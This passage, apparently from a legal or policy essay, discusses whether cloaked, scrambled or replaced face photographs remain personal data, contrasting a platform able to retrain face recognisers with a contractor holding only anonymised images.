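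A recipient of obfuscated photographs may still be covered by the law even without the key. A cloaked portrait is personal data for anyone who can recognise the face. If a platform could identify people in scrambled or replaced faces by retraining a recogniser, a regulator could reasonably treat retraining as a means the platform is likely to use, particularly if it already trains face matchers. Google would also know whose account the pictures were in and when the owner took them. A contractor who received only a folder of replaced faces, with no names, dates or recognisable rooms, could argue much more strongly that the pictures were not personal data in its hands. Either side could use the results of the five tests as evidence.
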